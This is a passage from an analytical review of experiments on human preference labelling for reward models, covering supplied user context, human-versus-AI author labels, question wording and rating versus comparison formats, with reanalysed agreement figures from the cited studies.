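The context consisted of follow-up questions and answers, like the question about hypertension in the coffee example. For a request for a five-day Swiss itinerary, the questions covered the traveller's budget, favourite activities and companions. AI models proposed the questions and several possible answers to each. The researchers kept the questions that all three models considered important, about nine per prompt, and GPT-4o picked a consistent set of answers, one per question. Together, the answers describe an imaginary asker, such as a traveller on a tight budget who is bringing the family and likes museums. A group of 251 people checked the questions and answers for 154 prompts and judged about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

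Raters then compared responses from two models in one of three settings:

- Neither the models nor the raters saw the context.
- Only the raters saw it, so they judged responses written without it.
- Both saw it, so the models could tailor their responses to the asker.

Three raters judged each of 100 examples for three pairs of models in three settings, making 2,700 ratings. The table gives the share of raters who matched the majority. The number in brackets is how many of the 100 examples all three raters agreed on.

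| Models compared | No context | Context for raters only | Context for models and raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% (30) | 75.0% (32) | 76.0% (37) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% (18) | 71.3% (29) | 74.7% (34) |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% (29) | 74.0% (32) | 74.3% (36) |

The paper doesn't report the bracketed counts, but they follow from its other figures. In the first cell, among examples with a majority vote, GPT-4o won 40.24%, Gemini won 48.78% and 10.98% were ties, which must be 33, 40 and 9 out of 82. So on the other 18 examples, one rater chose GPT-4o, one chose Gemini and one called a tie. If ties count as a third answer, an average of 70.67% requires 30 unanimous examples and 52 that split two to one.

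### Was agreement better than chance?

Raters who answer at random can score from 63% to 75% on majority matching, depending on how often they choose a tie, so the counts are more informative than the percentages in the table. Without context, the three raters who compared Claude and Llama were unanimous on 18 examples, split two to one on 62, and gave three different answers on 20. Two of these raters picked at random would agree 39% of the time (18 plus a third of 62, out of 100).

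The counts also imply that these raters called a tie between 9% and 30% of the time. If they otherwise chose at random, they would agree 34% to 42% of the time, so without context they agreed about Claude and Llama no more than chance would predict. When both the models and the raters had the context, agreement was 53%, compared with 33% to 38% expected by chance. For the other two pairs of models, agreement without context was about 47%, slightly above chance.

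Agreement rose in all six comparisons with the no-context setting, by 2.7 to 8.7 points. Only the largest rise, for Claude and Llama with context for everyone, was statistically significant. That pair also had the lowest agreement without context, and if that was partly due to chance, the rise exaggerates the effect of context.

Averaged over the three pairs of models, two raters agreed 45% of the time without context, 50% when only the raters had it, and 54% when the models had it too. If raters disagreed mainly because they imagined different askers, giving them context should have raised agreement by far more than five points. One reason for the small gain may be that the invented details often don't distinguish the responses. For example, knowing that a traveller likes museums doesn't help a rater choose between two itineraries that both include museums.

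Malaviya and colleagues checked this using only examples where one response satisfied more of the asker's requirements than the other. Agreement on these was 77% to 83%, which they present as 9 to 15 points above the baseline. However, that baseline matches the one for their AI judges to two decimal places, so either the wrong row was copied or the whole comparison describes AI judges. The figures also exclude ties, and without ties three raters choosing at random would score 75%.

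Raters who were given context also followed a different procedure. They marked whether each response met each of the asker's requirements before choosing a winner, while the other raters only chose a winner. Filling in a checklist makes people read both responses closely, which could raise agreement even if the details about the asker were irrelevant. Another group with a checklist based on the prompt alone would have separated the two effects.

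AI judges gained about 8 points on average from context, compared with 5 for people. The AI judges' instructions were to choose the response that incorporated more of the context, so part of their gain probably comes from applying the same explicit rule.

### Did context change which response won?

Malaviya and colleagues report that context can reverse which of two models raters prefer. The table shows how many of the 100 examples each model won by majority vote, followed by the number of majority ties.

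| Models compared | No context | Context for raters only | Context for models and raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, tie | 33, 40, 9 | 38, 47, 8 | 48, 30, 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, tie | 47, 30, 3 | 39, 31, 15 | 50, 22, 18 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Jamba 1.5 Large, tie | 33, 46, 6 | 33, 45, 12 | 43, 30, 14 |

GPT-4o lost to Gemini without context but won when both the models and the raters had it, and the order of Gemma and Jamba also reversed. Neither order changed when only the raters had context. The reversals therefore probably show that GPT-4o and Gemma adapt better to a described user, and they are not evidence that people change their minds about the same two responses. AI judges did change their preferences between the same responses, as giving context to the judges alone reversed the order in all three pairs.

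These totals could hide changes that cancel out, as context may have shifted preferences towards GPT-4o on some prompts and towards Gemini on others. A different group of raters judged each setting, so the study can't show how many raters would have switched. The human margins are also small, and a 33 to 40 split could easily arise by chance between two equally popular models.

Context also changed the reasons raters gave. GPT-4o sorted their written explanations into surface reasons, such as style, tone, format and length, and content reasons, such as correctness, relevance and completeness. Surface reasons were 5 to 7 percentage points less common when raters had context. Part of this drop comes from how the categories are defined, because content reasons include how well a response fits the context, which only raters with context can mention. Those raters had also just spent several minutes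 checking that fit.

### Pairs built so that the context decides

A fair test of whether context settles a judgement needs pairs of responses whose ranking depends on the context. Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of such pairs, which they call reasonable preference reversals. Each prompt has two responses and two contexts, and the response that is better under one context is worse under the other, so a rater who doesn't see the context can only guess the intended label.

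One of the prompts asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Response A covers the fruit's vitamin C, manganese and fibre, and traces Hawaiian pizza to Canada in the 1960s. Response B covers sales, the range of customers and supply chains. The contexts come in two forms:

| | Favours response A | Favours response B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criterion | Uses verified nutritional facts and historical data | Considers the economic impact on the food industry |
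| Scenario | A high school student is writing for a nutrition class | A high school student is preparing for a business studies competition |

Each response is a single paragraph describing what the essay will cover, not the essay the prompt requests, so a rater without context has little basis for choosing between them. The choice is easy once the rater knows about the nutrition class.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote almost all of this data. The researchers gave it prompts with no single correct answer and asked for two criteria and two good responses, with each response clearly better under a different criterion. It then wrote a scenario for each criterion, meant to imply the criterion without stating it. In separate steps, it filtered the results under instructions to reject anything doubtful. Of about 42,000 starting prompts, 11,167 remained.

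To check the labels, the researchers judged 100 randomly chosen examples with criteria and 100 with scenarios, without seeing the intended answers. They matched the intended answer on 97% of the criteria (95% interval 94% to 100%) and 95% of the scenarios (91% to 99%). If their mistakes were independent, two such judges would agree 91% to 94% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo, which helped write the pairs, matched the intended answer on 90% of the criteria but only 75% of the scenarios, so the researchers were much better at working out what a situation implied.

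These figures are close to the best that context can achieve. The researchers avoided ambiguous cases and acknowledged that this made the choice "rather 'easy'" once the context was known. The judges also knew how the dataset worked, so they could look for the one feature that the context favoured. In real use, the context rarely points so clearly to one of two responses. The study does show that people can choose nearly unanimously on prompts that look like matters of taste, if the context bears on the difference between the responses. Pitis and colleagues' argument for collecting contexts relies on judgements becoming easy in this way.

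### Profiles, situations and rubrics

Later studies gave raters richer descriptions, with mixed results. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, compared models' answers to programming problems from the viewpoint of invented users. On the original prompts of one benchmark, AI judges preferred GPT-5.1 to GPT-4o 9% of the time when judging for a beginner and 88% when judging for an advanced developer. The researchers then asked six graduate students to make similar comparisons for the same two users.

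On the original prompts, the students agreed with each other 94% of the time (kappa 0.80) and with the AI judges 89% of the time. But the study used only 32 comparisons, and the researchers chose short, easily judged ones on which at least two AI judges agreed. That selection would raise agreement with or without a description of the user. The researchers also rewrote the prompts for eight of the 32 to suit the user, and agreement on the rewritten versions was low. They attribute this to the longer responses and treat the result as inconclusive, but it suggests that more context can make the task harder.

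*PairPref*, the benchmark by Lu and colleagues, varies the situation while keeping the user's request the same. For example, a user with a stored preference for food spicy enough to numb the mouth asks, "What should I order?" In one situation the user is eating alone, and in the other the user is sharing a bowl with someone who got hiccups from the table sauce. The two annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether a stored preference applied in contrasting situations like these.

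Their agreement with the benchmark's own labels was lower. Both confirmed the intended contrast in 180 of 200 pairs. In another 16, they agreed with each other but contradicted the label, judging that the preference applied in the opposite situation from the one intended. All 16 were among the 107 pairs that the researchers had partly rewritten before the check, so the rewriting may have swapped the situations by accident.

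Knowing the situation almost always settled whether to cater to the user's taste, but it less often settled which replies were acceptable. Each pair of situations came with one reply that followed the user's stored preference, as an extra-spicy order does in the example. Across all 200 pairs, which covered 45 preferences, both annotators accepted this reply 78.5% of the time when the preference was meant to apply, and both rejected it 82.5% of the time when it was not. In 20 of the 400 situations, neither annotator found any of the four replies acceptable. Across individual replies, the annotators agreed 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. These figures measure acceptability, and a direct choice between two acceptable replies could divide raters further.

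A rubric also supplies context, because its writer must first decide what the asker needs. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts write short checklists of yes-or-no requirements after seeing only the prompt, not the responses. Some requirements were explicit in the prompt, and the experts inferred others from their picture of the asker. For example, a request for a walking tour for elderly people implies rest breaks and accessible routes.

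Zhang and colleagues then had two experienced annotators judge 100 difficult pairs of responses, such as ones where the worse response was longer or better formatted. The annotators judged each pair twice, once with the experts' rubrics and once with rubrics written by a Gemini model. They matched the dataset's preferred response 92% of the time with the experts' rubrics and 61% with the model's. This large gap suggests that the rubrics strongly influenced their choices. The study did not include people judging without a rubric, so we can't tell how much the experts' rubrics helped and how much the model's hurt.

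The failures are sometimes simple. For a request for sexualised content about a real celebrity, the experts' rubric was based on whether the response refused, and the model's on whether it supplied the requested details. Two raters who carefully followed the model's rubric would agree, but they would both choose the response that the experts considered unacceptable.

### Whose question do the raters answer?

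Suppose researchers take the question "Is coffee good for you?" and invent an asker with high blood pressure. Raters may well agree about what suits that person, but the real asker may be healthy. Critics can therefore object that supplying context increases agreement by replacing the user's question with an easier one.

This could mislead a reward model. In the earlier example of a plain response and a technical one, raters who pictured a novice chose the plain response 88% of the time, and those who pictured an expert chose it 1.8% of the time. If 80% of real askers are novices, raters who assumed that proportion would choose the plain response 71% of the time. If researchers instead described equal numbers of novices and experts, raters would choose it only 45% of the time. Raters would agree just as much about each asker, but a reward model trained on their choices without the descriptions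 would prefer the technical response.

Choosing realistic contexts isn't straightforward either. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) inferred descriptions of users from prompts and responses, and asked people whether each description applied. These people often disagreed about which askers were plausible (ordinal alpha 0.40). Most people who checked Malaviya and colleagues' AI-written answer sets found them realistic, but a realistic answer can still be rare.

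*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying scoring rubrics without using any human labels could make AI judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with people. In a secondary comparison, the full clarification procedure slightly reduced agreement with people on all three datasets, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. People might respond differently to clearer rubrics, but agreeing on a rubric would not make it right.

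The main reply is that raters without context may also be judging responses to a question the user didn't ask. Each rater imagines an asker, and neither the rater nor the developer records who it was. An invented context at least lets others check or change the assumption. Malaviya and colleagues argue for this reason that judging underspecified prompts without context produces arbitrary preferences, and their near-chance result for Claude and Llama fits that view.

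Often the context exists but raters are not shown it. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) tested how AI answers to the last message of a conversation change when the earlier messages are removed. According to an AI judge, the answer changed materially in an estimated 44.7% of cases, so raters who see only the last message may be judging a different request. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), AI evaluators that knew users' circumstances scored the safety of responses differently from evaluators that did not, especially for vulnerable users, and identified risks that the others missed. A gap remained even when the prompt included details that users might realistically mention.

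The objection holds if developers later discard the context and attach the choice to the bare prompt, because the label then records what suits an invented person. If they keep the context and give it to the reward model, the label is valid for that more specific prompt. The model must still infer which context applies to a real user, and its mistakes in doing so are the context-inference error in Pitis and colleagues' bound, but it no longer has to learn from labels that mix raters' unstated guesses. Malaviya and colleagues instead use context to compare how well models serve a range of described users, so those users need to be varied and plausible more than typical.

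Developers can ask raters which answer they would prefer to receive themselves, so that nobody has to invent an asker or guess that person's needs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this, but participants still changed about a third of their choices within three days. This approach also shows only what suits the people who took part.

The most direct test of supplied context would collect real askers' circumstances and choices, then check whether raters who know the circumstances match those choices more often than raters who don't. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) comes close. It asked raters to predict the answers of people described by short personas, for 300 cases with three raters each, and counted each person's own answer as correct. The raters were often wrong. AI judges did about as well, and the paper suggests that their accuracy was low because the personas contained too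 little information. But the study had no comparison group who saw no persona, so it doesn't show whether even a thin description helps raters predict a person's answers.

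## Experiments that change what raters are told about the author

Researchers can also keep the asker the same and change who raters are told wrote the response. The text doesn't change, so any shift in preference comes from the description. Most of these experiments compare a person's writing with an AI's, but reward models usually learn from pairs of AI responses, so the results only partly apply to them.

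### The same text under two names

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare a human-written text with an AI-generated one. Depending on the task, the workers chose the more readable of two versions of a Wikipedia introduction, the better of two summaries of a news article, or the more persuasive of two arguments on a controversial topic. Each task had 600 pairs, with three workers per pair.

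One group saw the texts as "1" and "2", guessed which one a human had written, and then chose between them. Another saw the true labels, "Human Generated" and "AI Generated". The researchers secretly swapped the labels for a third group. No worker saw more than one kind of labelling in the same task. The experiment produced 16,200 judgements.

A text earns one point for each of the three workers who choose it, and its score is the average over the 600 pairs. Dividing by three gives the share of choices. In the rephrasing task, the human text scored 1.464 without labels, which is 48.8% of choices, and rose to 64.8% with true labels. Zhu and colleagues report this as a 32.9% increase because they divide the rise by the starting score, and their headline figure of "over 30%" appears to be of this kind. In percentage points, the rise is 16. (For persuasion they report 26.1%, but their own table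 implies about 30%.)

A more direct measure compares true labels with swapped ones, because the same human text is labelled "Human" for one group and "AI" for the other. Haverals and Martin (2025) did this in *The human-authorship halo*, using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles. They paired 30 of the retellings, in English translation, with versions by GPT-4 and asked 556 people which text better matched a given style, such as Cockney or science fiction. Each person judged five pairs and saw either no labels, true labels or swapped ones.

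*Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested only true labels. Its 846 participants chose between a person's answer and an AI model's answer to popular online questions such as "What started WWII?", and the researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, which answer was which.

| Task | Human text chosen, no labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Effect of swapping, in points (95% interval) |
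| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rephrasing (Zhu and colleagues) | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 33 (30 to 36) |
| News summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 37 (34 to 40) |
| Persuasion (Zhu and colleagues) | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 32 (29 to 35) |
| Matching a style (Haverals and Martin) | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% | 14 (9 to 18) |
| Popular questions (*Users Favor LLM-Generated Content*) | 29.3% | 32.9% | Not tested | Not tested |

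These intervals treat every judgement as independent, so they are somewhat too narrow, but chance can't explain the effects of swapping labels. Assuming no rater goes against a label, about a third of Zhu and colleagues' workers followed it.

The effect on popular questions was much smaller. True labels raised the share of choices going to the human answer by 3.6 points (interval roughly 0.6 to 6.5), but two-thirds still went to the AI. The paper's full title adds "Until They Know It's AI", which suggests a reversal that did not happen. The paper's significance tests are also questionable because they group participants by gender, and three groups are too few for that method.

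Zhu and colleagues found an effect more than twice as large as Haverals and Martin did, and the reason is not obvious. The labels in Haverals and Martin's Queneau study named a famous author, which should have made the effect larger. But their participants had a specific style to look for, while Zhu and colleagues' workers answered broader questions and may have relied on the label to save effort. Decision times in the Queneau study give some support to this explanation, since people took about 116 seconds to decide without labels and about 90 with them.

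Shared labels can also make raters look reliable. When Zhu and colleagues swapped the labels on the news summaries, raters chose the AI summary marked "Human Generated" 76.5% of the time. Two raters who each choose at that rate agree at least 64% of the time, partly because of the false label, and that is close to the agreement rates for ordinary preference data.

Haverals and Martin also gave the task to 13 AI models. Swapping the labels moved the models' choices by 34 points (30 to 38), more than it moved people's. When the models explained their choices, they sometimes counted the same feature for a text under one label and against it under another. One model praised the invented words in Queneau's science-fiction version when the text was labelled correctly and dismissed them as excessive when it was labelled as AI-written. In a larger follow-up with 5,846 matched pairs of explanations,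 arguments about vocabulary changed sides about 30% of the time and arguments about clarity 9%. The human participants didn't explain their choices, so the study can't show whether people's reasons change in the same way.

### Rating one text at a time

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, 2026) reports 16 experiments on creative writing. Each participant read and rated one poem or story. The researchers told participants that either an AI or a person, usually "a participant in a prior study", had written it. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports a total of about 27,000 participants and an average fall in ratings of 6.2% under the AI label.

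The researchers tried repeatedly to remove the penalty. According to the paper's *Online Appendix*, it was smaller for stories about aliens in one experiment, but not in the next one to test this. Giving the AI a name and a gender increased the penalty in one experiment but not in two further ones. Describing the text as a person's work with AI help did not reduce the penalty either. In one experiment, 1,572 people read prize-winning stories by human writers. They rated the stories' appeal 0.39 points lower whether they were told that an AI had written them or that a person had used an AI.

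The 6.2% fall can't be compared directly with Zhu and colleagues' 33 points, because ratings and choices are on different scales. In the first creative-writing experiment, the correlation between the AI label and the quality rating was −0.07, so the label lowered ratings by about 0.14 standard deviations. In Thurstone's simplest case, an effect of that size would lead raters choosing between two equally good texts to pick the one labelled human 54% of the time instead of 50%. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the text labelled human won about two-thirds of the time. The tasks and participants differ, but raters who see both labels side by side may also use them as a tie-breaker.

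People can like AI writing even if they rate it lower when it is labelled as AI. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg gave 1,682 people six short stories, attributed to either their true authors or false ones. Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% more engaging, and liked them most when they thought a person had written them.

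### Is the label a bias or a reason?

Learning who wrote a text gives raters a good reason to change their preference only if it tells them something they can't judge by reading. Workers who have just read two paragraphs know which was easier to read, so the 33-point effect in that task looks like an error on their part.

The results for summaries are harder to judge. Zhu and colleagues doubt that fear of invented facts explains the effect, since they noticed none in the sample they checked, but the workers didn't know that. A worker who believes AI summaries sometimes contain invented facts, and doesn't want to check every line against the article, can sensibly treat "AI Generated" as a warning. That worker then chooses wrongly because the researchers lied about the author. Still, the label is a poor substitute for reading the article, which the workers had in front of them, and it affected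 their choices more here than in either of the other tasks.

If raters use labels in place of checking, the labels should have less effect when checking is easy. One of Queneau's exercises bans the letter *e*, and GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times. People chose that version in 12 of 31 cases when it was labelled as AI-written and in 6 of 33 when it was credited to Queneau, though with so few judgements the fall could be chance. AI judges chose it more often when it was credited to Queneau (64%) than when it was labelled as AI-written (29%), and some of them praised it for avoiding the letter.

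Readers can value a poem partly because of its author. Someone moved by a poem about grief may care whether anyone felt that grief. Literary critics have argued for decades about whether the author should matter. Haverals and Martin cite both Roland Barthes' essay "The Death of the Author", in which he argues that authorship should not govern interpretation, and experiments in which readers infer an author's intentions as they read.

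The creative-writing experiments tend to support the view that authorship matters to readers. Participants rated the same text as less authentic under the AI label, and in every experiment that measured authenticity, the penalty for the label was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for authenticity. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since people who like a story less may also call it less authentic. In another experiment, the researchers asked some of the 3,590 participants to judge artistry and others to judge objective quality and coherence. The penalty was about the same in both groups, which suggests that people apply it even when they should be judging the text alone. However, both groups gave their ratings on the same scale of appeal, and a reader can reasonably find a coherent story less appealing after learning that a machine wrote it.

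People can sometimes judge a text separately from its creator. Rae (2024), in *The effects of perceived AI use on content perceptions*, presented human-written news, travel, health and joke texts as the work of a person, a person with AI help, or an AI. Participants who thought AI was involved were less satisfied and felt more negatively about the creator, but their judgements of the content did not change.

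Even when readers have good reason to prefer a text because of its author, authorship is a bad basis for a reward model's scores, because an assistant's answers cannot have a human author. If raters favour texts they think a human wrote, the model can learn only the surface features that made them think so. Zhu and colleagues warn that training on human feedback could push AI systems in this direction.

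### When both responses come from an AI

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so a general dislike of AI writing should do little harm in ordinary preference data if it lowers both scores equally. The label "AI" matters when it lowers one score more than the other. Suppose response A cites three medical journals and response B cites nothing. A rater who knows that both came from an AI may suspect that the citations are invented and choose B. The same rater might have chosen A if told that both came from doctors. Choosing B could be a sensible precaution, but the choice still depends on a description of the author that the reward model may not have.

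Showing raters the model names can also favour one response, because the two usually come from different models or versions. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of names on 162 people. Each person used one GPT or Claude model for three tasks, after reading a page that described it either truthfully, as a better model, or as a worse one. Someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5, for example. Before the tasks, people told that their model was a better one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, while those told it was a worse one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed with use but did not close.

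The model people actually used had a detectable effect on the quality of the work they produced, but the description they were given of it did not. This part of the evidence is less solid because GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated only weakly with human raters' scores (about 0.3), although the human raters agreed no better with each other.

Morabito and colleagues conclude that the preference data behind public leaderboards measures expectations at least as much as it measures the models, but their experiment doesn't establish that. Participants rated their impressions of a single model whose name they knew, and never chose between two responses. Arena, also known as LMArena, hides the names of both models until the user has voted. The experiment's results apply more directly to products that ask users to rate a model whose name they know.

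### What raters guess when the names are hidden

Raters who aren't told whether a human or an AI wrote a text can still guess, and how well they guess depends on who they are. Zhu and colleagues' workers did no better than chance on rephrased and persuasive texts and guessed right 57% of the time on summaries. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 19 annotators tested in nine languages were right 87.6% of the time. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five experienced users still spotted AI articles reliably after AI had paraphrased them. Professional raters, who read AI responses all day, are probably more like these experienced users than like casual workers.

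Raters' guesses about who made something are also correlated with their preferences. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), participants saw unlabelled adverts and chose the AI's over a human's 59% of the time. The odds of choosing the AI advert were 0.40 times as high among those who recognised it as among those who thought a person had made it. If these figures cover the same choices, the first group chose it about 50% of the time and the second about 72%. The guess may have influenced the choice, but people may also assume that a person made whichever advert they like. Zhu and colleagues also found a link between guesses and preferences in their unlabelled group, which could be explained in either way.

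A rough calculation shows how much raters' guesses about authorship could matter. Suppose two texts are equally good and raters take a guess as seriously as a label, so the text they believe is human wins two-thirds of the time. The human text then wins 53% of the time if 58% of guesses are right, as in the advert study, and 63% of the time if 87.6% are right. These are likely to be upper limits, since people presumably trust a guess less than a label. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), which compared answers by therapists and AI models, found no significant relation between ratings and whether raters could tell the source, but its estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

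People may find it harder to tell AI models apart than to tell AI writing from human writing. But *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading AI models can identify a text's author, human or AI, from a single sample. It also lists AI models' writing habits, such as one-line paragraphs, mixed straight and curly quotation marks, and Gemini's use of common default names for invented people. Regular users may learn some of these habits, and Arena gives frequent voters feedback on their guesses by revealing the models' names immediately after each vote.

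A rater might choose a response because they like its one-line paragraphs, or because they recognise those paragraphs as typical of a favourite model. The recorded choice is the same in both cases, although only the first is a judgement of the response. Researchers could separate the two by showing different groups the same pair of AI responses with the model names swapped, as Zhu and colleagues did with "Human" and "AI", and measuring how much the names change raters' choices. To learn how often raters guess the model when no names are shown, researchers would need to ask a blind group which model they thought wrote each response. They would need to ask after raters had chosen, so that the question doesn't prompt them to guess beforehand.

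## Experiments that change the question, the scale or the medium

Researchers can also keep the responses and their authors the same and change only how they ask. Psychologists expect a settled preference to hold under such changes, a condition they call procedure invariance. If someone prefers response A to response B, A should come out ahead whether the person chooses between them or scores each one, and whether the person reads or hears them. Reward models rely on this condition because the Bradley–Terry model gives each response to a prompt a single score, whatever question the rater answered.

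### The wording of the question

*This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?* (Schoch, Yang and Ji, 2020) sampled 81 papers on text generation from 2019 and 2020. Of the 51 that used human judges, only 8 gave the wording of the question. Schoch and colleagues worry about questions that presuppose the answer, such as "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?", although their examples are hypothetical.

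*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wording with a simple game. A vehicle drives across a grid, losing a point for each move and gaining 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching the goal. Participants learned the rules and then chose between two short paths at a time. They could judge a path by the points it collected, or by its regret, meaning how far its moves fell short of the best ones available. These can conflict, because a detour for coins may collect more points but have higher regret than a path that heads straight for the goal and stops before reaching it.

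Three groups of nine people judged the same pairs, and each group answered a different question: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Choices fitted the points rule significantly better with the outcomes question than with the neutral one. The decision-making question moved choices towards the regret rule, but not significantly. In a version of the game with random teleports and ten people per group, a question meant to favour a third rule instead moved choices significantly towards the regret rule, though with groups this small the result could be due to chance. Teaching people to calculate points or regret had a clearer effect than rewording the question, although only the points rule carried over to a new game.

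These results apply only loosely to ordinary preference data, since the rules mostly coincide when raters judge single responses, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note. They would matter more when raters compare two long runs by AI agents, where one agent may succeed by luck and the other fail despite sensible decisions. A rater asked which run was "better" has to guess whether to judge the result or the decisions.

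Raters' judgements may also depend on how they think those judgements will be used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their judgements would train a system sometimes went against their own view to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

### Tighter instructions

Instructions can settle some of these questions in advance. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tests AI models that judge answers to questions about images. For each pair of responses, three experts marked each response correct or incorrect, then chose the better one or called them about equal. During pilot rounds, some experts raised ambiguous objections, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the photo didn't show which.

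The researchers rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and major omissions. Under the new instructions, "this is a photo of a person" fails as a detailed caption, even though it is true. The share of responses on which all three experts gave the same verdict on correctness rose from 61% to 75%, which means agreement between any two experts rose from 74% to 83%.

For comparisons, Yasunaga and colleagues report that "non-disagreement" rose from 63% to 75%, without defining the term. It probably means that no two experts favoured opposite responses, in which case random answers would score 56%. If it means only that the experts did not give three different answers, random answers would score 78%.

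The figures compare pilot rounds with the final annotation, not two randomly chosen groups. The paper doesn't report whether the same experts judged the same items both times, and practice may have contributed to the rise. Still, it is large, and the instructions addressed a disagreement the researchers had seen.

### Agreement on the wrong question

Tighter instructions can make raters agree more without making their labels better. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two responses users would prefer. Asked "Which is better?", each rater independently picks the users' favourite 70% of the time. Asked "Which has fewer factual errors?", raters almost always agree, but the response with fewer errors is the users' favourite in only 60% of pairs.

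| Instruction | Two raters agree | One rater picks the users' favourite | Majority of nine picks the users' favourite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Which is better?" | 58% | 70% | 90% |
| "Which has fewer factual errors?" | 95% | 59% | 60% |

Raters agree much less on the vague question, but it gives better labels. The example assumes that their errors on it are independent, so adding raters can correct them, whereas adding raters to the narrow question only increases confidence in the answer to a different question. If raters disagreed because they interpreted "better" differently, a larger panel would help less.

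The rewritten instructions for *Multimodal RewardBench* probably both clarified the question and changed it. The rule about omissions resolves an ambiguity in the word "correct", but the rule about major errors requires experts to overlook small faults that some users would mind. Testing whether the labels improved would need a standard from outside the rating task, such as the choices of the people who asked the questions.

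The right outside standard depends on whose preferences the developer wants. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, through their labelling instructions and their answers to contractors' questions in a shared chat room. They also used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff when selecting contractors. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this the extension model, in which raters extend the designers' judgement. Agreement with the researchers is the right test for that purpose, but it is weak evidence of what the customers who wrote the prompts wanted.

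### Rating one response or comparing two

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and the risky one a 33% chance of winning $16, with small losses otherwise. Of 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. The usual explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win, because both are amounts of money.

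Christopher Hsee found a different kind of reversal in 1996 by asking what people would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered $24 on average for the first dictionary and $20 for the second. People who saw both offered $19 for the first and $27 for the second. Anyone can see that a cover is torn, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another dictionary.

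Omissions in AI responses, like the number of entries, may be hard to judge without a comparison. A rater may notice that coffee response A lacks a warning about blood pressure only after reading B, whereas a rude tone or a spelling mistake is obvious either way. Comparison therefore seems better for catching omissions, but users normally see one response, so separate ratings may better predict how satisfied they will be.

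*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was an early test with AI responses, using 500 pairs from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated single responses from 1 to 7 and thirteen others compared the pairs, with four people judging each item. The researchers combined three people's judgements in each format and converted the ratings into preferences. The table shows the share of pairs with each combination of rating and comparison results.

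| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: response 1 | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: response 2 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave different results on 59.4% of pairs, which Bansal and colleagues present as a 60% contradiction. On 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and on 14.2% they produced opposite winners. When both produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time.

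Different people used each format, so it is unclear how much of this inconsistency comes from the format itself. Bansal and colleagues also found that a fourth rater's comparison matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, giving half credit when only one side said "equal". By the same scoring, the results from the two formats matched 63.1% of the time (40.6% plus half of 45%). Two majorities should match more often than a majority and a single rater, so the format probably had some effect, but asking new people the same question would have produced much of the inconsistency.

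Training a reward model on comparisons rather than ratings gave a clear advantage only when people also evaluated the responses by comparison. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's comparisons and another on its ratings, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with a reference model's, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points respectively, a difference too small to favour either model.

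Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, kept the raters the same while changing the task. They recruited 33 students from a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs from Anthropic's data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Each student rated single responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses in pairs. Two students judged each pair. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined to encourage personal interpretations.

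| Who judged, and how | Same result | Opposite winners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two raters, both comparing | 59% | 19% |
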